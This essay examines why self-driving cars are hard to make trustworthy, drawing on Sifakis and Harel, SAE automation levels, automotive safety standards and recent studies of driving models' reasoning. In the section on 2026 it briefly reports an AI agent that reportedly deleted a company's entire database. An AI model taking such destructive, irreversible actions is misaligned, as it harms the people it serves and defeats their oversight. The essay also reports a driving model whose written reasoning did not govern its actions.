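# Why trustworthy self-driving cars are hard to build: model-based engineering and end-to-end AI

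## What is claimed about self-driving cars, and what do the terms mean?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do the driver's work. They track the road and everyone on it, choose when to turn and when to give way, and operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. Engineers have two broad ways of building one. In model-based engineering, which aircraft makers have relied on for decades, they write down what the car must do, build explicit models of the car and its surroundings, and use those models to predict and check its behaviour before anyone rides in it. In an end-to-end system, they train a neural network to drive the car from camera images. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from adjusting a very large number of numerical weights on examples.

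Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, thinks that neither model-based engineering nor end-to-end AI yet produces a car that people have good grounds to trust. He comes from a field where people expect proof. According to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's profile *Joseph Sifakis*, he shared the 2007 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for work on model checking, a technique in which software checks whether a design can reach any state that breaks a stated rule.

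Sifakis put the argument in a 2020 lecture to the forum, *Why is it so hard to make self-driving cars?* The lecture begins with the predictions that such cars were just around the corner, which "went utterly wrong" after many billions of dollars of investment. He argues that a system that replaces a human operator in traffic is very different from a game-playing program or a personal assistant, because in traffic situations keep changing, goals conflict and people are always in the way. Model-based engineering falls short of that complexity. In his view, the end-to-end AI that companies are developing does not come with the strong guarantees that the job requires.

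Sifakis and David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, argue the same at greater length in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023). Their main objection to end-to-end systems is that nobody can explain well enough why such a system does what it does. They recommend a hybrid, in which learned parts handle what learning is good at and model-based parts make the decisions. They call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unforeseen events.

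The complaints about the two approaches are different. Engineers cannot finish a car with model-based engineering because they would have to work through every dangerous situation in advance, and open roads produce too many. They can finish a car with an end-to-end system, and it may drive very well, but they lack evidence that it will keep doing so. A city full of driverless taxis would therefore be good evidence that self-driving cars can be built, but much weaker evidence that anyone can guarantee they will keep driving well.

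### Who is driving?

The standard terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels of automation, which differ in how they divide the work of driving between the system and the person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
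| 0: no automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road and supervises throughout | Combined steering and speed control on a motorway |
| 3: conditional | Does the whole driving task in stated conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when asked | A traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
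| 4: high | Does the whole task in stated conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | Rides as a passenger | A driverless taxi within one part of a city |
| 5: full | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Rides as a passenger | A car that can take its owner to any address |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, a person supervises and is still the driver even if they stop paying attention. At Level 3 and above, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and is called an automated driving system (ADS). SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for both kinds of system.

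Level 3 causes the most confusion, and even the critics get it wrong. Sifakis and Harel describe it as requiring a human to supervise the autopilot, and call this "a very risky idea". Under SAE International's definition, the person need not supervise at all but must be ready to respond when the system asks, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. Sifakis and Harel's concern still applies under this definition, and may even be more serious, because somebody who has been reading a book has a few seconds to work out what is happening on the road and respond correctly.

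Manufacturers assign SAE International's levels according to what they designed a feature to do, not how the car performs in a test. A car designed for Level 4 therefore remains a Level 4 design while a test driver sits in it with hands near the wheel. SAE calls the levels "technical rather than legal", so a car's level does not determine whom a court should blame after a crash.

A higher level number does not mean a harder engineering problem. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed tracks behind barriers, while a Level 3 car on an open road in the rain has to handle far more varied conditions. The two have different operational design domains. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. An ODD might be a single military base in daylight at no more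 than 25 miles per hour, or it might be most of a city. When a Level 4 car is about to leave its ODD, it has to be able to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. This means coming to a stable stop, for example on the road shoulder.

A claim about a self-driving car is hard to assess until someone states the car's operational design domain (ODD). Sifakis and Harel accept this. They see a large gap between Levels 4 and 5, because restricting the area makes the surroundings more predictable and reduces the number of ways road users can meet. Their pessimism should therefore grow with the size of the ODD and be strongest for a car meant to go anywhere.

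Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 2025 it carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in parts of several American cities. These services are Level 4, and each is limited to a set area. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to private owners for use on a much wider range of roads, but the driver must watch throughout, which makes it Level 2 despite its name. The predictions that Sifakis mocked in 2020 look less foolish for cars that stay within a set area than for cars without such limits.

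### One left turn, built two ways

In a country that drives on the right, a car is waiting at a junction to turn left on a plain green light. There is an oncoming car, and a pedestrian is about to cross the side street that the first car will turn into. Engineers call the car they are designing the ego vehicle, to tell it apart from the others.

In a modular stack, separately built parts handle the turn in sequence. Perception software uses data from the cameras and other sensors to list the objects around the car, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning then selects a manoeuvre, here to go now or to wait, and a path, which control converts into steering angle, acceleration and braking. Sifakis and Harel divide the work into five functions, but the route from sensors to steering is much the same. They estimate that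 the whole cycle has to repeat about every tenth of a second, which is some fifty times in a five-second turn.

Suppose the turn takes five seconds, and perception passes planning an estimate that the oncoming car is 100 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. The oncoming car would arrive in 7.2 seconds, which leaves a margin of 2.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle turns if the pedestrian leaves room. If the oncoming car is really travelling at 70 kilometres per hour, it arrives in 5.1 seconds and the margin is only 0.1 seconds, even though planning worked as designed with the speed it received. If the pedestrian steps out halfway through the turn, the ego vehicle has to stop in the path of the oncoming car. Sifakis and Harel regard such manoeuvres as the hardest goals for a car, harder than keeping a distance or finding a route, because the car has to remain safe and controllable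 among other road users whose next move is uncertain.

After a near miss like that, an engineer can open the log, find "50" where it should have read "70", and start fixing perception. Being able to trace errors this way is the main attraction of a modular stack. The division into parts is also a weakness, because each part works from the output of the part before it. If the list has no field for, say, an oncoming driver who waves the ego vehicle through, planning never gets that information.

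An end-to-end system makes the turn with a network trained as a whole, which takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or steering and speed commands. Engineers don't have to design an intermediate list of objects. The network may well represent the oncoming car's speed across thousands of internal numbers, but its designers did not specify where, and they cannot count on finding it. If the ego vehicle cuts across too late, there may be no single wrong value to correct. The engineers can collect more examples of such turns, retrain the network and test whether its behaviour has improved.

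These two designs are the ends of a range, though much of the debate about them wrongly treats them as the only options. A modular stack usually contains neural networks already. Sifakis and Harel call them the best technology currently available for perception, and engineers can also train the prediction and planning parts. When an end-to-end network outputs a path, ordinary control software still makes the car follow it, and a company can add a separate check on the path before the car follows it.

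"Modular" and "model-based" therefore do not mean the same thing. A car can have separate parts and still depend, in the first of them, perception, on a network that nobody can fully explain. Sifakis and Harel mention a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Careful planning software cannot correct that error, because it receives a traffic light as input. The objection that Sifakis and Harel raise against end-to-end systems thus applies, in part, to nearly every self-driving car. Their own examples show how hard the labels are to apply. They name Waymo, along with Nvidia, as a developer of end-to-end systems based solely on machine learning, but Waymo's engineers have for years described separate perception, prediction and planning parts, many of them learned.

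### What would count as safe?

When a company calls its car safe, it may mean any of several things, and people on both sides of this debate switch between these meanings.

The weakest claim is that the car drives well on average. If an ADS completes 99.99 per cent of its left turns without trouble, a fleet making a million left turns a day will still get a hundred of them wrong every day. An average also depends on which miles are counted, since a thousand miles of empty motorway include no left turns across traffic. Sifakis and Harel make this point about simulation, rejecting the idea that a low enough risk per simulated mile comes close to guaranteeing safety. Some miles test the car much harder than others, and somebody has to show how the simulated miles relate to real ones.

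A stronger claim is that the car drives more safely than people do. Supporting it requires a comparison with human drivers' record on similar roads and for the same kinds of crash, with enough driving for the difference to be more than luck. Most of the public wants to know whether this claim is true, and a company can support it without explaining how its software works. In a 2019 lecture, as reported in SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, Sifakis complained that makers of these cars treat statistical evidence as sufficient, and parodied their reasoning: "I've driven a hundred million miles without accident. Okay that means it's safe."

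He wants a strong guarantee, meaning evidence, by proof or by rigorous engineering argument, that dangerous failures stay below a stated, very low rate as long as stated assumptions hold. The usual benchmark comes from aviation, and Sifakis and Harel give it as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of flight, or one in a billion hours. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, or 36.5 million hours a year in total, that rate would allow one failure in about 27 years. Sifakis and Harel doubt that rigorous methods will get autonomous systems to that level of confidence, which is a large concession because they prefer those methods. They suggest that people should probably lower their ambitions for full autonomy and divide the work between human and machine. A strong guarantee can use a different rate from aviation's, as long as it states the rate and the assumptions behind it.

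A car can meet one of these standards and miss another. An ADS might crash half as often as human drivers over a very long record, even though nobody can predict what it will do at a junction unlike any it has met. Conversely, a proof that a left turn is safe can assume that oncoming traffic never exceeds 60 kilometres per hour. The proof is valid under that assumption, but it doesn't show that the turn is safe when an oncoming car is travelling at 70.

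There is a serious objection to demanding a guarantee that an ADS is safe. A seventeen-year-old gets her licence by passing a short test, without any proof that she is safe, and if an ADS crashes less than she does, holding it back for lack of a proof will lead to more deaths. The best reply is that thousands of cars run the same software and share any flaw in it, whereas one driver's mistakes are hers alone. The software also changes. SciLogs reports Sifakis's point that Tesla may update its cars monthly, while aircraft makers cannot alter their software or components in that way. A record built up over a hundred million miles belongs to the versions that drove them, so the company still needs some argument that the new version will do as well. This seems a good reason to ask for more than a mileage total, though it falls well short of showing that the right number is one failure in a billion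 hours.

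## Is driving a harder problem than playing games or assisting people?

Computers beat the best human players at chess and Go years before anyone could hail a driverless taxi, and AI assistants now answer difficult questions in most fields. Sifakis does not consider either success good evidence about driving, and he begins his argument by describing what driving involves.

### Five functions, ten times a second

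An autonomous agent is a system that pursues goals in changing surroundings without human help. Sifakis and Harel divide its work into five functions. A self-driving car needs all five when it waits to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, with a pedestrian near the side street.

Perception picks out the car, the pedestrian and the green light. Reflection, which here means building a model of the surroundings, places these on a map of the junction and adds what each might do next. The oncoming car could brake or speed up, and the pedestrian could stay on the kerb or step out. Goal management then chooses a set of goals that the car can pursue together from everything it is meant to achieve. "Hit nobody" is always in the set, while "turn now" is included only if the model shows enough room. Planning works out the steering, braking and acceleration needed to meet the chosen goals. Knowledge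 management maintains a store of facts and methods for the other four functions, such as how hard a given type of car can accelerate, and is supposed to add to it when the car meets something new.

The cycle repeats every tenth of a second, or 18,000 times in a half-hour trip. In each cycle, the oncoming car moves 1.4 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. If the ego vehicle has already started its turn, unfinished goals from earlier cycles limit the new choice, since a car halfway across a lane can't go back to waiting behind the line.

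A thermostat needs none of the five functions, because it receives a plain number and follows a fixed rule. An end-to-end network has to do most of this work internally. The list therefore describes what needs to be done but doesn't specify how to build a car. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) has since regrouped the functions into three modules around a shared memory, one of which monitors the car's own battery, brakes and sensors. He calls the design a theoretical model.

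### Chess, chatbots and cars

The comparison below is with a board game such as chess and with an assistant that only answers questions.

| | Board game | Question-answering assistant | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and complete | Few; a good answer is partly a matter of opinion | Traffic law, plus local custom and exceptions |
| Observation | The whole position | The whole question, though not always what the user meant | Part of the scene, through imperfect sensors |
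| Simulator | Perfect, because the rules define the game | Poor, because users are hard to imitate | Approximate |
| Retries | Free | Usually cheap | None after a serious crash |
| Deadline | A game clock | The user's patience | Set by moving vehicles, many times a minute |
| Goals | Win | Several, sometimes in conflict | Safety, progress, legality and comfort, often in conflict |
| Other agents | One opponent, who takes turns | Usually one user, who takes turns | A changing number, all moving at once |
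| Human check before the output takes effect | Easy | Usually possible | No time for one |

Planning has the same basic form in a game and in traffic. *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) describes an agent that controls some actions while its surroundings produce the others, and its plan has to work whatever the surroundings do. A state is safe if it isn't itself a disaster and the agent has at least one action that leads to another safe state, however the surroundings respond. The plan has to keep the agent in safe states and still get it to its target.

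Sifakis stresses that the number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially, but this can't be what makes driving harder than chess, because the number grows much faster in chess. Suppose the ego vehicle can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and two other road users have three options each. That makes 27 combinations per step and more than 14 million after five steps. In chess, with about 30 legal moves for each side, there are 900 combinations for each pair of moves and some 590 trillion after five pairs.

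A chess program searches a correct tree, which contains every legal move and nothing else, whereas a driving program's tree may leave out a cyclist falling off or a van hidden behind a bus. Real drivers also vary their speed and timing continuously, so giving each driver three options is a simplification. The rules of chess also simulate the game perfectly, so programmers can let the program play itself millions of times and rely on what it learns.

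The rules of the road are less tidy than those of a game. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, list cases that human drivers handle routinely, such as a police officer's hand signals, a badly marked diversion, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop. In the last case the goals conflict, and no rulebook ranks them. Harel and colleagues also point out that people may take more liberties with a robot than with a human driver. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always yield, they may step out more often, making traffic different from what engineers modelled before launch.

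Driving is easier than assisting people in one respect. Sifakis groups autopilots with chess programs as "technical systems", whose outputs testers can objectively judge as correct or incorrect. Whether an assistant's answer was fair or unbiased depends on who is judging. People can normally agree that a collision happened, even though they may argue over who caused it.

### The physical world and the other cars

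Sifakis and Harel add two sources of difficulty that would remain however intelligent the software became. The first, reactive complexity, is how tightly a component is tied to its surroundings. The simplest components take an input, compute, and return an output, with no tight deadline. At the next level, programs such as video encoders process a continuous stream, and a late result can be wrong. Embedded components go further and act on a physical environment. Cyber-physical components are the most complex, because their design must also account for the mass and momentum of the machine they control. A car can hit someone even when its software correctly decides to brake, if the decision comes too late for the tyres to stop the car in time.

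Architectural complexity concerns how the components work together. The controllers in a smart building are fixed in number and position, whereas cars enter and leave a road, move around, and follow different rules for interacting when merging, overtaking or driving round a roundabout. Sifakis and Harel describe total system complexity as the product of reactive and architectural complexity, but they give no units for either, so the product is only figurative.

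They also conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible", which goes further than their evidence. They base this on the fact that some methods for verifying systems with a fixed set of parts run into undecidability when the number of parts is not fixed, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. But even when a general problem is undecidable, people may be able to prove many particular cases, including useful ones.

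Their best example of trouble between cars is the American four-way stop, where the driver who arrives first goes first, and drivers who arrive together yield to the one on their right. If four cars arrive at the same moment, each has a car on its right, so if all four keep strictly to the rule, they wait forever. Every car is obeying the law and none is in danger. An engineer who tested each car on its own against a rule-abiding simulated driver might find nothing wrong.

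Sifakis later distinguished invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, which must hold at every moment, from transient goals, such as crossing the junction, which are finished once the car achieves them. All four cars keep their invariant goals but never achieve their transient ones. Human drivers resolve this by waving or edging forward. Programmers could copy them by making each car wait a random time before creeping out, as long as the others give way to whichever moves first. This deadlock is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it. Sifakis and Harel call it trivial and worry instead about the deadlocks that nobody has thought of.

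Sifakis gives the real example of a fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours because, he says, each car's optimisation algorithm contributed to a total jam. The magazine article he cites is about the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which he doesn't mention. A power cut can put out traffic lights and interrupt communications, so the incident is weak evidence for his explanation. It does fit his broader point that the trouble may appear only when many cars meet the same unusual conditions at once.

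### Which differences are left in 2026?

The contrast between driving and assisting people is now the most outdated part of the comparison. In 2018 Sifakis put personal assistants and game-playing programs in the simplest class of agent, which turns an input into an output without taking its surroundings into account. That was fair for a program that answered a question and stopped. By 2026 companies let AI agents run commands, change files and spend money for long stretches with little supervision. Sifakis's reference list includes a May 2026 news report about an agent that reportedly deleted a company's entire database. Often no one checks the output of such agents any more before it takes effect, and some of their mistakes, like a car's, can't be undone.

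He does argue that an assistant's errors compound. If it translates a request into a database query correctly nine times in ten, it gets ten queries in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The same calculation would greatly understate a car's reliability, because a car runs 36,000 cycles an hour and doesn't need every one to be perfect. If perception misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the car has lost a tenth of a second and will usually have time to respond. The dangerous errors are those that persist from cycle to cycle, as when the software keeps treating a lorry as open sky.

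Not all games are like chess. Sifakis discusses a football-playing robot, which works from moving images and has to act in real time against opponents who move at the same time. Driving is therefore not the only task that requires acting quickly among other agents. Unlike a self-driving car, though, the robot plays on a marked pitch under a short rulebook, and it can try again after misjudging a tackle.

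Driverless taxis are some evidence against Sifakis's 2018 claim that autonomy is a kind of broad intelligence, since they carry passengers within set areas without anything like general intelligence. Harel and colleagues had already said that general, human-like AI isn't a prerequisite for trustworthy autonomous systems. A company can choose an operational design domain (ODD) that leaves out the roads its cars can't handle. An assistant's makers have much less control over what people ask of it, so the assistant's job is probably harder in terms of breadth.

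The remaining differences aren't unique to cars, but driving combines them. Driving has no perfect simulator, and it puts a heavy machine among people who never agreed to take part. The machine has to act before anyone could review its decision, and a bad enough decision can kill someone. A software agent in charge of a chemical plant might share all of these conditions. Most assistants and nearly all games lack at least one, so their makers can find mistakes at little risk in ways that a car company can't on the open road. This supports Sifakis's demand for stronger evidence before a launch, but it doesn't show that driving needs more intelligence.

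### Does a car need common sense?

Sifakis and Harel also argue that people understand a scene by working in two directions at once, up from what they see and down from what they know, whereas machine learning works only upwards. Their main example is the autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They say no human could make this error, because everyone knows that traffic lights can't be in the sky. They also say that people recognise a stop sign half covered in snow from its size, colour and place, while a neural network has to learn stop signs in every kind of weather.

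The moon example is weaker than it looks, because traffic lights often hang over the road with only sky behind them. The moon differs in that it never gets closer and has no junction underneath. Still, an experienced driver uses these cues without thinking, and the autopilot evidently failed to use them.

Since then, developers have built driving models that use knowledge from text. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can write out some reasoning in words, and plans a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes one that gives a short causal explanation linking what it sees to a driving decision. NVIDIA reports that it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on hard cases than a version that output only a path, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters in simulation. It ran in 99 milliseconds on a real car, just inside Sifakis and Harel's tenth of a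 second. NVIDIA also agrees with much of their criticism. It says end-to-end systems trained by imitation are brittle in rare, dangerous situations, where their causal understanding is limited.

In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled more than 416,000 video frames with the objects that mattered to each driving decision. Training on these labels improved path prediction across eight models and cut the time per frame by 0.32 seconds on average, so some of these models must have been taking several times longer than a tenth of a second. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, also describes long verbal reasoning as too slow for real-time driving.

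*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests fairly directly whether models understand what they see. It sorts the objects in recorded street scenes by their effect on the ego vehicle. A green light may be the reason the car is moving. A pedestrian beside the crossing has no effect yet but would if she stepped out, and a parked car may be irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues then put 7,285 questions to 13 models, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Four models did worse than guessing, though unreadable answers were marked as wrong, which may account for part of that.

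Cosmos-Reason-2, a general vision-language model not specifically trained to drive, scored highest. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model built on it, scored 36.9 per cent, so training it to drive had apparently made it much worse at these questions. Yet its predicted paths were the fourth most accurate of the 13 models. Across all the models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between answering well and predicting the path well (r = −0.1), though with only 13 models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

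They also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning with text that called for quite different manoeuvres, and the model's path didn't change. If that result is general, the written explanation can't be used to learn why the car acts as it does. But they ran this check on a single scene, and all the models were small, at around eight billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the software in any commercial taxi. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a broader test of the same thing, which includes removing from the scene an object identified in the reasoning and measuring how far the path moves.

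These findings don't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's. Training a model to write causal explanations could improve its driving even if the finished model makes little use of them. But the results do conflict on reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this improved the model's reasoning by 45 per cent, as scored by another AI model, and made it more consistent with the car's actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) finds a tension between the quality of a leading driving model's reasoning and how well it drives after such training. Sifakis and Harel's description of machine learning as working only from the bottom up is out of date, but nobody has shown that the newer models can identify what matters in a scene as reliably as a competent driver can.

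### What a driving test leaves out

Sifakis's 2026 paper restates the complaint about common sense as a distinction between two kinds of property. Behavioural properties, such as safety and security, depend only on what a system does in response to its inputs, so testers can look for violations from outside. Cognitive properties depend on how the system reaches its decisions. If a car runs a red light, an outside observer can't tell whether its software lacked the rule or had the rule and gave something else priority. Sifakis writes the second case as does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N)), meaning agent x performs action a while knowing that its norms N forbid it. To check the "knows" condition, an engineer needs access to what the agent knows.

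When a person passes the ordinary driving test, the examiner assumes they have a mental model of the world, understand the traffic rules, notice what other drivers intend, and can make an ethical judgement when something unforeseen happens. A machine that passes the same test "possesses none of these", Sifakis says, so it shouldn't get a licence just for passing.

"None" is too strong, because some of the models in *CausalDriveBench* did much better than chance on questions about cause and effect. It is also fair to ask why cognitive properties should matter to anyone outside the car. A pedestrian on a crossing wants the car to stop and doesn't care why it does. Sifakis partly concedes this when he says that if developers give a machine a rule against running red lights and it runs one, that is simply a safety failure.

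The better reason to care is that an examiner sees perhaps forty minutes of driving and has to predict years of it, on roads the test didn't cover. With a human candidate, she can rely on what she knows about people in general, for example that somebody who copes with a busy junction will cope with a quiet one. Sifakis reports that this assumption doesn't hold for AI autopilots in simulated tests. Without it, each success in a test is evidence about much less of the driving that follows. A written explanation from the car could partly compensate, but only if the explanation determines what the car does.

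## How does traditional safety engineering earn trust, and what stops it on open roads?

Engineers have worked for decades to keep cars from braking when they shouldn't, and their approach shows the strengths of traditional safety engineering. Self-driving cars also brake when they shouldn't, sometimes with every part working correctly, and the traditional method does not handle those cases well.

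### From a hazard to a test

The main standard for this work is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first define what belongs to the system they are analysing, such as an electronically controlled braking system, and then look for ways it could hurt somebody.

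Safety engineers have several methods for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, they take each function and ask what would happen if it were missing, too strong, too late or unrequested. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start with a broken part and trace the effects up through the system. America's road-safety regulator, NHTSA, applied both methods to a conventional hydraulic braking system and used the results to develop possible test scenarios.

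Engineers next rate each hazard in a particular driving situation. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) applies this procedure to a self-driving project at Continental, a German car-parts maker. Engineers rate severity from 0 to 3, exposure (how common the situation is) from 0 to 4, and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm) from 0 to 3. For example, the brakes might come fully on at 108 kilometres per hour on a motorway, with another car one second behind. Someone could die, so severity is 3. Cars often have another car behind them on a motorway, so exposure is 4. The driver behind has some chance of reacting in time, so controllability might be 2.

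The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D and sets how strict the later work must be. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them up: a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Unintended braking scores 9 here, so it is ASIL C. In a driverless car, no driver can override the brakes, so a cautious team might raise controllability to 3 and arrive at ASIL D. These ratings are illustrative, and real teams argue about them.

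The engineers use the rating to write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without a valid request". To make this goal testable, they need to add numbers, which they can calculate here from physics. At 108 kilometres per hour, both cars travel 30 metres per second, and the gap between them is 30 metres. If the faulty brakes slow the first car by 8 metres per second every second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks to 21 metres and the second car is closing at 12 metres per second. Even if the second car then brakes just as hard, it hits the first at a closing speed of 43 kilometres per hour. But if the braking system detects the fault and releases the brakes within 0.2 seconds, the gap shrinks by only about two metres before the second driver responds. So the engineers can require that no unrequested hard braking lasts longer than 0.2 seconds.

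They then divide the 0.2 seconds among the parts. Two sensors measure the position of the brake pedal. A controller has 50 milliseconds to detect a mismatch between them and another 50 to choose a response, which leaves 100 for a valve to release the pressure. A technician can test this on a bench by feeding one sensor a false reading and timing the valve.

Engineers draw this process as a letter V, called the V-model. Down the left side, they break requirements for the vehicle into requirements for systems, then components, then code. Up the right side, they test the code against the component's requirements, the components against the system's, and the whole car against the safety goal. Every test therefore checks a specific requirement, and an engineer can trace the 50-millisecond limit back to the car behind. When NHTSA analysed the accelerator control of electric vehicles in this way,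 it arrived at 7 safety goals and 202 requirements, a list that a team can work through.

### One failure in a billion hours

For the worst hazards, engineers also set a maximum failure rate. In civil aviation, the limit for failures that would destroy an aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The strictest level for railway signalling allows each safety function between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. ISO 26262's hardware target for ASIL D is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

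Engineers calculate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour from the measured failure rates of the parts and the redundancy in the design, because testing alone would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If one failure in a hundred takes out both channels, perhaps because they share a power supply, that chance rises to about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort finding shared causes of failure.

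Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same input. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore requires disciplined development, with stricter reviews and tests where a mistake would do more harm, instead of setting a failure rate for code. Hardware data support the 10⁻⁹ that Sifakis and Harel use as a benchmark, but for software the figure depends on the judgement that enough care leaves very few dangerous errors. The airlines' record is a good reason to trust that judgement, but neither aircraft makers nor carmakers can confirm by measurement that their software meets 10⁻⁹.

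Mathematical proof can replace some of the judgement. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and its engineers developed the safety-critical software with the B method. They wrote the requirements as mathematical statements, refined them step by step into a program, and proved that each version was consistent with the one before it.

This approach suits railways. Sifakis gives the example of an automatic train shuttle, whose controller receives plain numbers for the position and speed of the cars and the state of the equipment. Engineers can usually design, in advance, a fixed controller that keeps the shuttle safe. But their proof depends on the model. If the model has the wrong braking distance for wet rails, the train can overrun even though the proof is valid. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna,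 Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), a report on a seminar of safety experts, notes that proofs from formal methods depend on context and are never absolute.

### The same hazard with nothing broken

A self-driving car may brake hard on the motorway because its perception software classified a shadow as a pedestrian, even though no sensor failed and the code ran as written. This hazard falls outside ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues point out that a company can follow the standard and still make an unsafe product.

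The remedy for the faulty pedal sensor, ignoring its false requests, doesn't work here either, because a controller that ignores requests from perception will eventually ignore a real pedestrian. Engineers would have to require the car to brake hard for pedestrians but not for shadows, and that requirement would need a definition of a pedestrian.

A person is easy enough to define in ordinary language, but hard to define in terms of what a camera records, which is millions of numbers for colour and brightness. The definition would have to cover every arrangement of those numbers that shows a person, including a man in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume and a road worker half hidden by a van, but exclude a life-size photograph of a model on the side of a bus. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe this as a gap between requirements, which people write in terms of meaning, and networks,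 which recognise objects as collections of pixels. How to connect the two is an open problem.

The lack of a definition is a bigger obstacle than the neural network itself, as an example from aviation shows. ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers first built it as a large table that gave a manoeuvre for each combination of sensor measurements. Researchers later trained neural networks to replace the table and proved that the networks met stated requirements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, explain that this was possible because a well-defined, bounded system already existed to supply the requirements. They expect the method to suit some planning software in cars, but not cameras and other perception systems, whose specifications have no such bounds.

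Researchers can define a property called pointwise robustness over pixels. A network f is robust at an image x if f(y) = f(x) for every image y within a chosen distance η of x, so that small changes to the image don't change the label. This is a poor substitute for a definition. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that nobody can list in advance all the images near which the label should stay the same, and that of two images at the same distance from x, one may look identical to x and the other quite different. A more basic problem is that robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. A network that labels a shadow as a pedestrian is still robust at that image if it gives the same label to every image within η.

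To get round the missing definition, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae of the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO propose in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) that engineers treat the test data as the requirement. In their example, 40 per cent of the test images show a fine day, 30 per cent a fine night, 20 per cent a rainy day and 10 per cent a rainy night. The network has to recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent by night.

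This gives testers something to check, but the 90 per cent, unlike the 0.2 seconds, wasn't worked out from what would happen on the road. Nor does it show how often a network that misses one pedestrian in ten would miss the same person for a full second. At ten images a second, the chance would be 10⁻¹⁰ if the misses were independent. They are not, because a coat that blends into a hedge in one image will probably blend into it in the next, so one cause can produce many misses, just as a shared power supply can make several parts fail together.

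### A design that nobody can read

In the V-model, a design comes between the requirements and the code, and a reviewer can read it to see why the program should work. A learned component has no equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues say that engineers design how a network learns but not what it will learn. A reviewer who read every line of the code that runs the network still wouldn't know how it handles shadows.

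Kuwajima and colleagues propose treating the training data as an indirect design, and recording the network's structure and training settings so that others can repeat the training. Any company should keep such records. But a reviewer who finds ten thousand pictures of pedestrians in the rain still doesn't know whether the network learned from them to recognise people or umbrellas.

Engineers also know many of the ways ordinary parts fail. Metal fatigues, memory chips lose bits, and programs read past the end of a list. Troubitsyna and colleagues call such knowledge a fault model and say that learned components don't yet have one, so testers have no theory of where to look for faults. The lack of a fault model also undermines calculations of how much redundancy helps, because two networks trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistakes. The seminar listed as an open research question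 whether several unreliable networks could make one reliable system.

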